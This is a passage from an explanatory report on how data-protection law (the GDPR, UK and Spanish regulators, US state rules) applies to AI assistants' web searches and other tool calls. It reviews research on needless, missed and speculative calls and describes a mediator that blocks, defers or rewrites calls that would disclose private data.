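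"Objectively indispensable" is arguably too strict a standard for web searches. The Court uses that phrase for one legal ground, processing that is necessary to perform a contract. It generally treats minimisation as a matter of proportionality, and recital 39 of the GDPR refers to whether other means could "reasonably" achieve the purpose. The deployer therefore probably does not have to prove that the assistant could not have answered without searching. A search that removes a real risk of giving the wrong tax limit should meet the proportionality standard. No court has ruled on how much a search must improve the answer when it also discloses something private, so the deployer has to judge that.

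#### Stored memories and speculative calls

Some assistants also use what they remember about the user when they write a query. The closest ruling is *Schrems v Meta*, which the Court of Justice of the EU summarised in *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024). Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had challenged Facebook's use of his data for targeted advertising. The Court held that data minimisation does not allow a company to use all the personal data it has for targeted advertising without any time limit or distinction between types of data.

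An assistant that can search years of saved conversations for anything that might improve a query does something similar to what Meta did. The comparison is imperfect because the assistant is doing a task the user asked for, while Meta was selling advertising. Even so, the comparison makes "we already had the data" a weak defence. A deployer could reduce the risk by setting an age limit on memories and excluding some types, such as health information, from queries.

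The most useful regulatory statement on speculative calls comes from the ICO, which tells organisations not to give agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". The ICO was discussing what an agent may read, not what it may send. But if possible future usefulness does not justify letting an assistant read information, it is hard to see how it could justify disclosing that information to another company. The early search for "unfair dismissal lawyer" would have little legal support on this view.

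However, some organisations the ICO consulted want agents to have broad access from the start, because context helps them perform better and give more personal results. Others warned that too little access to data and tools would significantly limit what agents can do. The ICO replied that agents can develop lawfully only if organisations build tools to manage access, and compared this to the security practice of giving each employee only the permissions their job requires.

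The AEPD addresses outgoing data more directly. It describes tool calls as "de facto partial outputs" that may contain personal data, even though they are not addressed to the user, who may never notice them. It warns that an agent with too much freedom to call tools can disclose information unnecessarily if it has not been prepared to tell relevant information from irrelevant. Its suggested measures include lists of permitted services and checks on the parameters of each call.

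### Does the query contain health or other special-category data?

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing certain categories of personal data unless one of a limited set of exceptions applies. These categories include health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin, trade union membership and sexual orientation, but not money worries, however private. The severance query contained none of these kinds of data, but it would have if the assistant had added that a union was representing the user.

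A query can fall under Article 9 without naming an illness. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court ruled that the details customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription. This holds even when the customer might be buying for someone else, because some probability that the medicine is for the customer is enough. By that reasoning, a weather query containing the address of the user's cancer centre is probably health data if the recipient can identify the user. It would be health data for the deployer either way, because the deployer knows the user's account.

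Explicit consent is the most obvious exception for a general assistant, but the ICO thinks it may be hard to obtain unless people have a genuine choice, for example because the service also works without the sensitive data. A user who tells an assistant about an oncologist has not obviously agreed to let it share that with a weather company. The user also cannot consent for a coworker or relative whose illness is mentioned in an email.

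Another exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". In *Schrems v Meta*, Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion, but the Court held that this did not entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation, obtained outside the platform, for personalised advertising. A deployer should therefore not assume that an assistant may add a sensitive detail to a query just because the user once discussed it publicly.

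An agent may also infer such facts during an ordinary task. The ICO advises organisations to assess in advance whether this could happen and, if it could, either to find a valid exception or to restrict the agent technically. For most external calls, restricting the agent is easier. If the assistant sends the weather service only the city, the deployer no longer has to justify disclosing the hospital.

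### Does the data leave the region?

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to recipients outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). A transfer is usually lawful if the European Commission has formally decided that the destination protects personal data adequately, or if the sender and recipient have signed the Commission's standard contractual clauses. The Commission's 2023 decision for the United States covers only companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, so an auditor has to check that each American recipient is on the framework's list.

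A vendor's promise to keep data in Europe is separate from what the law requires. Microsoft excludes web queries from its EU Data Boundary, so customers know that the queries may leave it, but they can't tell from the exclusion whether the transfer is lawful.

Page fetches are harder to handle than searches. A deployer can sign a contract with one search provider, but an assistant that opens links may contact a server in any country, run by someone the deployer has no agreement with. The practical solution is to keep personal data out of the URLs the assistant requests.

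*EDPS v SRB* may help here too. Stalla-Bourdillon argues that if a foreign recipient cannot identify anyone from the data, there is no restricted transfer, even though the data is still personal for the sender. She adds that the sender will probably still need a contract to keep the data anonymous in the recipient's hands, and should consider what potential attackers in the recipient's country might already know. The Court did not rule on transfers, so this is her inference.

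### How US rules compare

The US has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, but several states have data minimisation rules, and the federal law HIPAA sets its own for health organisations. These rules differ mainly in what the data has to be necessary for.

| Rule | Standard | Necessary for what? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 5(1)(c) | Limited to what is necessary | The controller's specified purpose |
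| California, CCPA regulations, section 7002 | "Reasonably necessary and proportionate" | A purpose the consumer would reasonably expect, or another compatible purpose that the business disclosed |
| Maryland Online Data Privacy Act | "Reasonably necessary and proportionate" for collection; "strictly necessary" for sensitive data | A specific product or service that the consumer requested |
| HIPAA's Privacy Rule | Reasonable efforts to limit health information to the "minimum necessary" | The intended use, disclosure or request |

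California's regulations are unusually specific about how to decide. A business has to consider the minimum information that the purpose requires, the possible harm to consumers and any extra safeguards. One example of harm in the regulations is that precise location can reveal a person's health through visits to healthcare providers. This closely resembles the case of the oncologist and the weather service. Consumers' reasonable expectations depend partly on how apparent it is to them that other companies are involved. A user who sees only a chat window may not expect a search provider and a business directory to receive parts of the conversation. If a purpose fails these tests, the business needs the consumer's consent.

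Maryland's law has applied to data processing since April 2026 and is stricter. Because it ties necessity to what the consumer requested, a deployer cannot pass the test by describing its own purpose more broadly. Its rule on sensitive data, which includes health data and precise location, covers sharing as well as collection. A speculative call containing a health detail would be very hard to defend as strictly necessary. Unlike California's law, Maryland's does not protect people acting as employees.

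HIPAA exempts disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment from the minimum-necessary standard. A hospital could not use that exemption for a web search, because a search engine is not a healthcare provider. The hospital would also have to show that HIPAA allowed it to give patient information to the search engine. Microsoft's business associate agreement would not provide that permission for Copilot's web queries.

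### Guidance, enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

The regulators' documents carry different weight. According to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, the ICO explicitly states that its report is neither guidance nor a formal regulatory expectation. The AEPD calls its document guidelines, but they do not bind courts or other countries' regulators. The CNIL finalised several recommendations on AI in 2025, mainly about how companies develop AI systems and choose training data.

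In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted guidelines on two related subjects, anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI, according to Europrivacy's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI*. The anonymisation guidelines are more relevant to outgoing queries. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which follow *EDPS v SRB*, the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and not for another. That version was a draft, with public consultation ending on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

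No regulator appears to have penalised a company over an assistant's external calls. The closest cases come from advertising. According to a notice on Europrivacy, Norway's regulator fined Xandr, an advertising technology company, €8.6 million for processing the personal data of people who used the dating app Grindr. The regulator found that Xandr had no legal basis for the processing and no valid exception allowing it to process data on sexual orientation.

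In July 2025, the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million to settle a case brought by California's attorney general, who alleged that it had shared with advertisers the titles of articles people read, including titles that suggested a diagnosis. A search query can reveal an illness in much the same way. But the alleged sharing was for advertising, and an assistant that searches on the user's behalf has a better justification for disclosing data.

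The EU may also change the GDPR itself. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One amendment would have made clear that information is not personal data for a company merely because someone else could identify the person. *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) describes this as the Commission's own interpretation of *EDPS v SRB*. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the amendment, and the Council, which represents the member states, rejected it in a February 2026 document.

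The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the current definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation. Negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament had agreed its own position, so deployers still have to follow the existing text. Even the Commission's version would have done little for the company running an assistant, because that company can identify its own users. It would mainly have helped search engines say that they receive no personal data.

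Another proposed change would create an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data in the development and operation of AI systems. The Council supports it with added safeguards, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The Commission drafted the exception for sensitive data that remains in a system despite efforts to keep it out, and its text required companies that could not remove such data to protect it from disclosure to third parties. So although the exception covers the "operation" of AI systems, it probably would not permit a live assistant to send a diagnosis to a search engine.

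### Does the duty of accuracy justify frequent searches?

A deployer accused of searching too much has a serious defence because the GDPR also requires accuracy. Under Article 5(1)(d), personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and the controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. The ICO acknowledges that language models can invent convincing facts. If a search prevents such an error, the deployer can argue that the accuracy requirement supports searching.

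The defence of making an external call is strongest when a user asks about a named person. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Norway for a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as having murdered two of his children. According to noyb, ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI made it search the web when users asked who someone was. The search protected the man's reputation, but it required his name. Avoiding the call to limit disclosure would have done him much more harm.

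The accuracy principle applies only to personal data. This year's tax-free limit is a fact about tax law, so the principle does not by itself require the assistant to look it up. The principle arguably does apply when the assistant tells the user "you will owe no tax on this payment", because that is a statement about an identifiable person. The ICO notes that different contexts may need different levels of statistical accuracy, depending on the risk of harm. A statement about someone's tax bill would therefore justify more checking than one about their favourite restaurant.

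A deployer also cannot use accuracy to justify sending excess data, because it must comply with all the principles in Article 5 together. The tax search would have been just as accurate without the employer's name and the sum, and the arithmetic mistake in the letter needed no search. The accuracy defence is also weak for speculative calls, because their results may never be used in an answer.

Searching can make an answer less accurate. The AEPD warns that agents may rely on outside sources that are outdated, incomplete or biased, especially if nobody has set up a way to check them. The ICO describes "cascading hallucinations", in which an agent passes an invented fact to other tools or agents and the error spreads. A deployer that justifies its searches as improving accuracy should therefore be able to show that they reduce errors in its own product.

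The accuracy defence can justify a search when the assistant is about to make a claim about a person that the model cannot reliably get right without it, and a mistake would matter. It does not justify searching by default for every request. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for demonstrating compliance, so a deployer that relies on this defence should record which errors it expects each type of search to prevent.

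## Deciding whether a call is needed at all

A deployer who claims that searches prevent errors can test this by running the same requests with and without the search tool. If the answers are equally good, the search was unnecessary. This comparison doesn't settle whether a call was legally necessary, but it gives the deployer evidence.

### The with-and-without test

1. Collect requests typical of the deployment and write down what a correct answer to each would contain. Invent the personal details, because the test itself sends calls.
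2. Remove the tool and have the assistant answer each request several times.
3. Restore the tool, require the assistant to use it, and repeat.
4. Let the assistant decide for itself, and record whether it calls the tool.

The second and third steps show whether a call would help, and the fourth shows what the assistant does in practice. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, compared these three conditions using real web searches. They separate need (the model cannot give an acceptable answer alone) from utility (the tool improves the answer). A model can need help that the tool cannot give, as when Copilot searched the web for a coworker's shipping decision. A test that only checked whether the model failed without the tool would have counted that search as necessary.

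The deployer also has to decide how reliable the model must be without the tool. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had each model answer every question ten times without a tool, and counted the tool as needed if any answer was wrong. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) called a problem simple if the model solved it in at least half of eight attempts. A problem that a model solves nine times out of ten needs a tool by Cheng's standard but not by Zeng's. The looser standard might be enough for film trivia, but the stricter one is more appropriate for tax questions.

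A test of whether a model needs external calls applies only to that model, so deployers should repeat it whenever the model changes. In Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic test, the small model Llama-3.2-3B needed a calculator for 52% of the problems, and the larger Qwen3-8B for 14%. Choosing a small model that can run on the user's own machine may therefore keep the conversation local but require more external calls.

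In an invented example, a firm tests its staff assistant on 20 requests. Searching improves the answers to 8 of them. When the assistant decides for itself whether to search, it runs a search for 11 of the 20.

| | Assistant searched | Assistant did not search |
|---|---|---|
| Searching improves the answer | 6 | 2 (missed calls) |
| Searching does not improve the answer | 5 (needless calls) | 7 |

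Five of the assistant's 11 searches (45%) were needless, and it failed to make two of the eight searches that would have been useful (25%). In one needless search, it looked up the employer's name when the user only wanted a letter checked. In one missed search, it gave an old figure from memory instead of looking up this year's tax-free limit.

The firm then tells the assistant to search sparingly, and the number of searches falls from 11 to seven. If the assistant has dropped two needless searches and two useful ones, it now makes three needless searches and misses four useful ones. An auditor who counted only searches would see a 36% improvement, but the assistant still makes seven wrong decisions out of 20.

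### How often models call without need

Zeng and colleagues gave models a Python interpreter, which runs short programs, and school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset. On the simple problems, the models averaged 0.93 calls per problem. Leading models used through an API averaged 0.53 calls, general-purpose open models 0.86, and models trained with reinforcement learning to use tools 1.42. Individual models ranged from 0.09 for GLM-4.6 and 0.10 for GPT-5.2 to 3.09 for ReTool-32B.

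The models barely adjusted their tool use to difficulty. The leading ones averaged 0.58 calls per hard problem, only slightly more than per simple problem. Having the tool also lowered their accuracy on simple problems from 93.2% to 86.4%. Part of that drop may be an artefact, because the researchers chose the simple problems by how well each model had done without the tool, so lucky runs would have raised the 93.2% figure.

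Web search is more relevant to privacy than a Python interpreter, which can run locally and disclose nothing. Wu and colleagues asked models to describe 500 people, organisations and other subjects taken from real chat logs, and scored the factual accuracy of the answers from 0 to 1. The table shows four of their seven models, with the share of requests for which each model searched the web in brackets.

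| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B-IT | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |

GPT-5.5 searched for about a third of the requests and did no better on average than if it had never searched. It could have done better by searching about as often but for different requests. The hindsight score probably exaggerates the possible gain, because picking the higher of two scores for each request would raise the average even if searching made only a random difference. Qwen searched far too often, while Mistral never searched and lost a lot of accuracy.

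The average also doesn't show that some searches made answers worse. For GPT-OSS-120B, searching improved 44% of the answers that needed help but worsened 32% of those that were already good.

A model can call tools too often on one kind of task and too rarely on another. Cheng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B called a calculator needlessly in 38.2% of arithmetic problems and missed a needed call in 3.5%. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the same model searched needlessly in 13.2% of cases and missed a needed search in 17.9%. The four small open models they tested made the wrong decision about whether to call a tool in 26.5–54.0% of cases in arithmetic and 30.8–41.8% on the factual questions. A single setting that made Qwen3-8B call tools less often would have helped with arithmetic but probably made its factual answers worse.

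An assistant can search too many times even when a request does need a search. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's o4-mini make up to 19 rounds of searches per question. The first search improved accuracy the most, and accuracy levelled off after about seven, while the cost kept rising. They also tested questions that were ambiguous, rested on a false premise, or could not be answered yet, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Across nine models, the models correctly declined to answer 54.7% of these questions without search and 47.7% with it.

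### Why models overuse tools

Zeng and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that models misjudge what they can do alone. The researchers measured this by having models attempt each problem 1,024 times without tools. When tools were available, Qwen3-8B still averaged 2.2 calls per problem on the problems it nearly always solved without them, and it often made no calls on the problems it almost never solved alone.

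The second explanation is the way developers train models to use tools. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model attempts many problems and receives a reward when its final answer is correct. In simplified form, the researchers say a call is worthwhile when:

P(correct with tool) − P(correct without tool) > (λ / R) × extra cost of the call

Here R is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the weight training gives to cost. If training rewards only the final answer, λ is zero, and even a tiny gain in accuracy justifies a call.

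The training experiments support this. During such training, one model with 7 billion parameters went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem. The researchers then subtracted 0.05 from the reward for each call in a correct solution. In later tests, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way made 1.7 calls per problem, compared with 5.1 under the usual reward, and its accuracy fell by 1.1%. A larger model made 1.1 calls instead of 2.8 and became slightly more accurate. Every call carried the same penalty in these experiments. A developer could set a larger penalty for calls that disclose more about the user, but Zeng and colleagues did not try this.

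The first explanation, that models misjudge their own knowledge, is less secure. Cheng and colleagues examined the models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt. A simple classifier could often tell from them whether the model would need a tool, even when the model then made the wrong choice. Most of the errors arose between that internal signal and the action, which the researchers call a "knowing-doing gap". The signal was weaker for factual questions than for arithmetic, though, perhaps because a long sum looks hard while an obscure fact may not. So the models may partly misjudge their own knowledge after all, especially on factual questions, where a deployer has to decide about web searches.

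### Reducing needless calls without losing useful ones

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to use its tools less. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* with a benchmark called When2Tool. It has 18 small simulated environments, each with its own tools, that cover calculations, factual knowledge, and procedures with many steps, such as finding a free slot among ten meetings. Each environment has easy tasks that most models can do without tools, medium tasks, and hard tasks that almost always need a tool. The researchers invented the people and events in the hard knowledge questions so that models could not answer them from memory.

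Without special instructions, the models called tools almost by default. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Telling them that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly reduced calls, including useful ones. The table compares these instructions with the researchers' own method, Probe and Prefill, using averages over six models.

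| Change from the default | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only if necessary" | 9 fewer calls per 100 tasks; accuracy −0.3 points | 4 fewer; −1.9 points | 6 fewer; −1.0 point |
| "Use sparingly" | 55 fewer; −6.3 points | 35 fewer; −11.1 points | 46 fewer; −8.4 points |
| Probe and Prefill | 66 fewer; −1.1 points | 24 fewer; −0.8 points | 48 fewer; −1.7 points |

The instruction to use tools sparingly avoided about as many calls as Probe and Prefill but reduced accuracy five times as much. A general instruction makes the model less likely to call a tool on every task, even when it needs one. Asking the model to reason first about whether it needed a tool avoided more calls on easy tasks, but accuracy on hard tasks still fell. It also lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 83.1% to 47.9%, because the model kept writing that it would call a tool without producing a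 valid call.

Probe and Prefill requires some preparation. The researchers ran the with-and-without test's no-tool step on 900 training tasks, labelled each task by whether the model failed, and trained a simple classifier, the probe, to predict that label from the hidden states. For each new request, the method then works as follows:

1. The model reads the request, and the software copies its hidden states before it writes anything.
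2. The probe estimates the probability that the model needs a tool, and the software compares it with a threshold chosen by the deployer.
3. The software writes the opening of the model's reply. If the probability is below the threshold, the opening states that the model can solve the task directly. Otherwise it states that the model needs a tool. The model continues from there and can still do the opposite.

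The whole process adds less than a millisecond. It reduced calls by 38% overall and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. A deployer can adjust the threshold to choose how much accuracy to risk for each saved call, which the prompts did not allow. On Search-o1, a more realistic test of assistants that search, the method cut search calls by up to 56% without reducing accuracy.

This method requires access to the model's hidden states. Vendors and organisations that run open models themselves have that access, but a firm that buys ChatGPT or Copilot does not. Such a firm can still control which tools the assistant can use for each task.

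### The effect of offering an unneeded tool

Having a tool available can make a model worse at answering questions that do not need it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) tested six models on 500 questions in ten subjects, first without a tool and then with one from the same subject that could not help. For example, a model with a tool for current weather might be asked which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. The models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without the tool, but only 63.5% when it was available.

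Needless calls explain only part of the drop in accuracy. On average, the models called the tool in about a quarter of the trials. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called it in just 7.8%, yet its share of correct answers fell from 99.4% to 23.4%. In one case, it correctly named an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tool, but with the weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the tool as a limit on what it was allowed to answer. Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, called the tool in 76% of trials and answered only 38% of the questions correctly. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast were almost unaffected.

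The researchers then added a short instruction to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. They told the model that tools are optional and do not limit what it may answer, and that it should answer directly if the tool does not suit the question. This raised the share of correct answers across the six models to 88%. Llama improved the most, from 38.0% to 83.6%.

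The instruction also made some models worse at questions that did need the tool. GPT-OSS 20B went from calling the tool for 94.4% of those questions to 72.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on them fell from 95.4% to 86.8%. Llama and Flash-Lite, however, improved on both kinds of question, so a deployer has to test the instruction on the model it uses. The study used one tool at a time and asked each question once per condition, and newer models may behave differently.

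Because of these results, a deployer running the with-and-without test has to remove the tool completely for the "without" condition. If the deployer instead counts cases in which the assistant had the tool but didn't use it, some answers will be bad because the tool was there, and searching will look more useful than it is. The results are also a reason not to connect every tool to every conversation. An assistant that drafts letters may not need maps or weather, and it can't send data to tools it doesn't have.

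### What each error costs

If an assistant skips an external call it needs, the user can get a stale or invented answer. In Xie and colleagues' tests, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, so a deployer who turned it off to protect privacy would give up that gain. The harm depends on how the user acts on the answer. A user might waste a trip because of an old opening time, or accept a bad settlement because of an old tax limit. An invented accusation can also hurt a person who never used the assistant, as in the noyb complaint about ChatGPT.

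A needless call wastes time and money, and can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin et al., 2026) had models answer factual questions from memory, then gave them a deliberately wrong tool result. Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept their correct answer in only 6.5–17.1% of cases. When the model was wrong and the tool was right, they followed the tool in 86.0–93.1% of cases. Such models mostly follow the tool whether it is right or wrong, so a call helps when they don't know the answer and can hurt when they do. Larger models may be better at rejecting wrong tool results.

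No study appears to have counted the personal data in needless calls, so their effect on privacy is largely unknown. The studies of tool overuse described here measured calls, accuracy and compute use, but not privacy. Probe and Prefill reduced calls by 38%, but it may not have reduced disclosure by the same amount. The calls it removes might be harmless lookups, such as the capital of France, while those that contain a diagnosis or an address remain.

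More calls seem to reveal more about users. Duan and colleagues found that a model correctly guessed 20.87% of users' attributes from one to five calls, and 29.26% from 21 to 40. They call this an association, because the tasks that produced more calls may also have revealed more in other ways. They also did not separate needless calls from useful ones.

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured whether assistants read more data than a task required, but not what they sent out. In one type of case, an assistant that needed two laboratory results could request either those two fields or the patient's whole record. Across 1,182 invented cases, ten models took in sensitive data they did not need at rates from 6.77% to 51.95%. Models that completed more tasks generally had higher rates, although GPT-5.1 completed 85.7% of tasks with a rate of only 20.56%. The researchers built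 the cases to test for this behaviour, so the rates do not show how common it is in ordinary use. Data that an assistant has read can end up in a later query, but the study does not show how often that happens.

A deployer can fill some of this gap with its own test. In the staff assistant example, the deployer could read the five needless searches and note which name a person, an employer or an illness. Twenty requests are too few for a reliable rate, but a few hundred would show which types of request cause needless disclosures.

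### When a search should be the default

A search is justified when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the harm from what it discloses. Nobody can calculate this precisely for each request, so a deployer needs defaults for common types of request.

| Type of request | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking, summarising or translating text the user supplied | No search | The assistant already has the material |
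| Well-established general knowledge | No search, if the model passes the test without it | A search adds little and may introduce errors |
| Prices, current law, tax limits, who holds an office | Search | The facts may have changed since training |
| A serious claim about a named person | Search | A false answer could harm that person |
| A colleague's decision or another internal matter | Search internal files only | The public web is unlikely to have the answer |
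| A current fact that the assistant can find only by disclosing something sensitive | Ask the user first | Both a wrong answer and the disclosure could do serious harm |

When these defaults conflict within one request, the assistant should apply the relevant default to each part. For the severance letter, it would search only for the tax-free limit.

For facts that change, the deployer should not rely on the model's own assessment of whether a call is needed. A model can consistently give a figure that was correct when its training ended but is now out of date, so repeating the question ten times would not reveal the problem. The deployer also has to keep the correct answers in its test up to date. Otherwise a model that gives last year's tax limit would pass, and the test would count a search for the current limit as unnecessary.

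## Holding back calls sent in advance

The with-and-without test helps a deployer decide which calls are worth making. That decision comes too late if the software sends a call while the model is still determining what is needed.

### Why software sends calls early

An assistant normally waits each time it uses a tool. *SPORK* (2026) puts this wait at 16% of total running time in a test with company databases, 19% in one with real web searches, and 37% in one that combined searching with opening pages. In the last test, the median call took 1.19 seconds, but the slowest 5% took at least 70 seconds.

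Delays matter most in speech. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit for a natural spoken exchange at about one second, but reasoning and tool calls can add several seconds. The paper's assistant starts calling tools while the user is still talking. It ran 1.3 to 1.7 times faster with large cloud models, with a minor loss of accuracy.

OpenAI's *Latency optimization* recommends running steps in parallel if they don't depend on each other. If they do, it suggests starting the second step on a guess about the first's result, and cancelling the second if the guess was wrong. Its example is writing a story while a check decides whether the request is acceptable. Cancelling works well there because the unused story is never sent to anyone new, but an unused web search has already reached the search engine.

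Developers of these systems have mostly worried about calls that change something. Hooper and colleagues label each tool by hand as safe or unsafe to run early. Tools that only read data are safe, and the software holds calls to the others until the user has finished. Raymond F (2025), in *How Do You Handle 'Speculative Tool Calling' in a Voice Loop*, gives similar advice, saying that after a wrong guess on a read-only call "the only cost is wasted compute". In one example, a user says "I don't want to check the weather" and the system contacts the weather service before it has processed the "don't". That call is harmless enough, but Raymond F also recommends early calls for account balances and calendars.

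*Speculate with Memory* (2026) treats a run with wrong guesses as identical to one without them, because the software discards the unused work. The assistant takes the same course of action either way, but the recipient's records still include the calls sent on wrong guesses.

One newer design can avoid the problem for some tools by running the guesses on an isolated snapshot of the environment. Liu, Kundu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents*, and report that it cut the running time of a customer-service test by 18.59%. A deployer could copy its own database this way, but not a live search engine.

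### Calls issued and calls used

Mohammadi and colleagues compare two logs. One lists every call the software issued, and the other lists only the calls whose results it used. They apply this to the tenant who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early:

| Time | Call | Recipient | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | "tenant rights lease termination penalty" | Search engine | Yes |
| 0.15 s | "available apartments near me" | Search engine | No |
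| 0.25 s | "current personal loan rates" | Loan-rate service | No |

The last two are what the researchers call ghost tool calls, which the software sent, someone outside could observe, and the assistant then abandoned. To measure the harm, they compare what each recipient recorded with what it would have recorded if the assistant had sent only the calls it used. The search engine recorded two queries instead of one, and the loan-rate service recorded one instead of none. The first search adds almost nothing to the harm, since the search engine would have received it a moment later anyway.

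Deleting the data later or allowing only read-only calls would not have kept the two abandoned calls from these companies, so the software has to decide how to handle a speculative call before sending it.

### Five possible decisions

In the researchers' design, a mediator checks each call and chooses one of five actions. The table shows how each action would apply to a search from the severance example, in which the assistant looked up "unfair dismissal lawyer" plus the user's town before anyone had asked for a lawyer.

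| Decision | What the mediator does | What the search engine receives |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Sends the search unchanged | The full query, with the town |
| Rewrite | Replaces the revealing words | A general query, such as "types of legal adviser" |
| Substitute | Looks in a directory stored on the deployer's own system | Nothing |
| Defer | Holds the search until the assistant needs it | Nothing, unless the user asks for a lawyer |
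| Block | Refuses the search | Nothing |

The mediator works through its rules in a fixed order:

1. It blocks the call if the tool or destination is not on the deployment's list.
2. It defers a speculative call if the assistant is unlikely to need the result. The model estimates this probability when it proposes the call, and the prototype's default threshold is 0.7.
3. It rewrites any highly sensitive arguments.
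4. It uses a local substitute if the rules require one for that destination.
5. It defers the call if the task has used up its budget of sensitive calls.
6. It allows whatever is left.

If a label is missing or no rule covers the case, the mediator defers or blocks the call. Suppose the model gives the lawyer search a probability of 0.3. The mediator holds the search at the second step. If the user then asks for a lawyer, the mediator checks the search again as a needed call and may still reword the query, though a search for a nearby lawyer must include the town.

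The prototype keeps the substituted local result even when the call turns out to be needed, so the user could get a lawyer's old phone number from a stale directory. The researchers suggest sending the real call once the assistant has committed to it.

The mediator also has to act before the details of a call enter logs, retry queues or monitoring systems. In one test, a model read a run log that contained only the first 20 characters of each argument, along with tool names, decisions and rough timings. It identified the user's sensitive topic in 24% of cases, compared with 26% when it read everything the tool's operator received.

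### How much the abandoned calls disclosed

In the main experiments, the researchers gave each task a hidden label for a sensitive topic, such as a health, legal or money problem. They showed Claude Opus 4.7 the calls as the tools' operators would have recorded them and asked it to pick the label from a list. In the first experiment, they fixed in advance which calls the assistant would use, so any difference had to come from the abandoned calls. In the other two, a live model planned the calls. The table gives the share of labels Opus picked correctly.

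| Control | Fixed plans, 30 tasks | Live planner, 30 tasks | Live planner, 150 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speculation | 44% | 34% | 8.0% |
| Speculation without controls | 97% | 49% | 10.4% |
| List of allowed tools | 97% | 49% | 10.4% |
| Read-only tools | 97% | 49% | 12.4% |
| Scrubbing the log afterwards | 97% | 50% | 10.4% |
| Removing personal identifiers from free text before sending | Not tested | 47% | 11.8% |
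| Deferring unlikely calls | Not tested | 32% | 8.0% |
| Rewriting | 53% | 4% | 2.9% |
| Local substitution | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Random guessing | 3% | 3% | 0.7% |

The ranking is much the same in all three columns. Allow-lists and read-only rules failed because a search engine is a permitted, read-only tool, and the query reveals the topic. Removing identifiers such as names and phone numbers made no clear difference, since a query such as "tenant rights lease termination penalty" contains none.

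The size of the effect is far less consistent. Using unrounded figures, speculation added 52 percentage points with the fixed plans, 14 with a live planner, and only 2.4 in the largest test, where the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.052). The 150-task scores are lower partly because Opus had 150 labels to choose from. Still, the jump from 44% to 97% shows that abandoned calls can give a topic away, but it doesn't estimate how much they usually do. Opus also did worse without a list to pick from. Averaged over all the controls, its descriptions of the topic in its own words came close in meaning about 13% of the time, compared with 33% correct picks from the list.

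Rewriting and substitution scored even lower than no speculation when a live model planned the calls, probably because the mediator also changed calls the assistant needed. In a separate run of the 150 tasks, practically no calls reached an outside provider with substitution, so its 0% is close to the result of disconnecting the tools and is weak evidence about speculation. The result for rewriting is more useful, and it held up with a real search service. When the researchers sent the queries to DuckDuckGo, Opus identified 49% of the topics without controls and 4% with rewriting.

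The live planner typically proposed eight calls per task, and the assistant abandoned 82% of them in the 30-task set and 89% in the 150-task set. These shares are high partly because the planner included calls it rated unlikely to be needed. The average probability it assigned to a call was 0.39 in the smaller set and 0.35 in the larger one. A product that sends only likely calls should abandon fewer. In the 150-task test, a probability threshold of 0.3 reduced the calls from about 8 per task to 5.4, and a threshold of 0.7 reduced them to 1.

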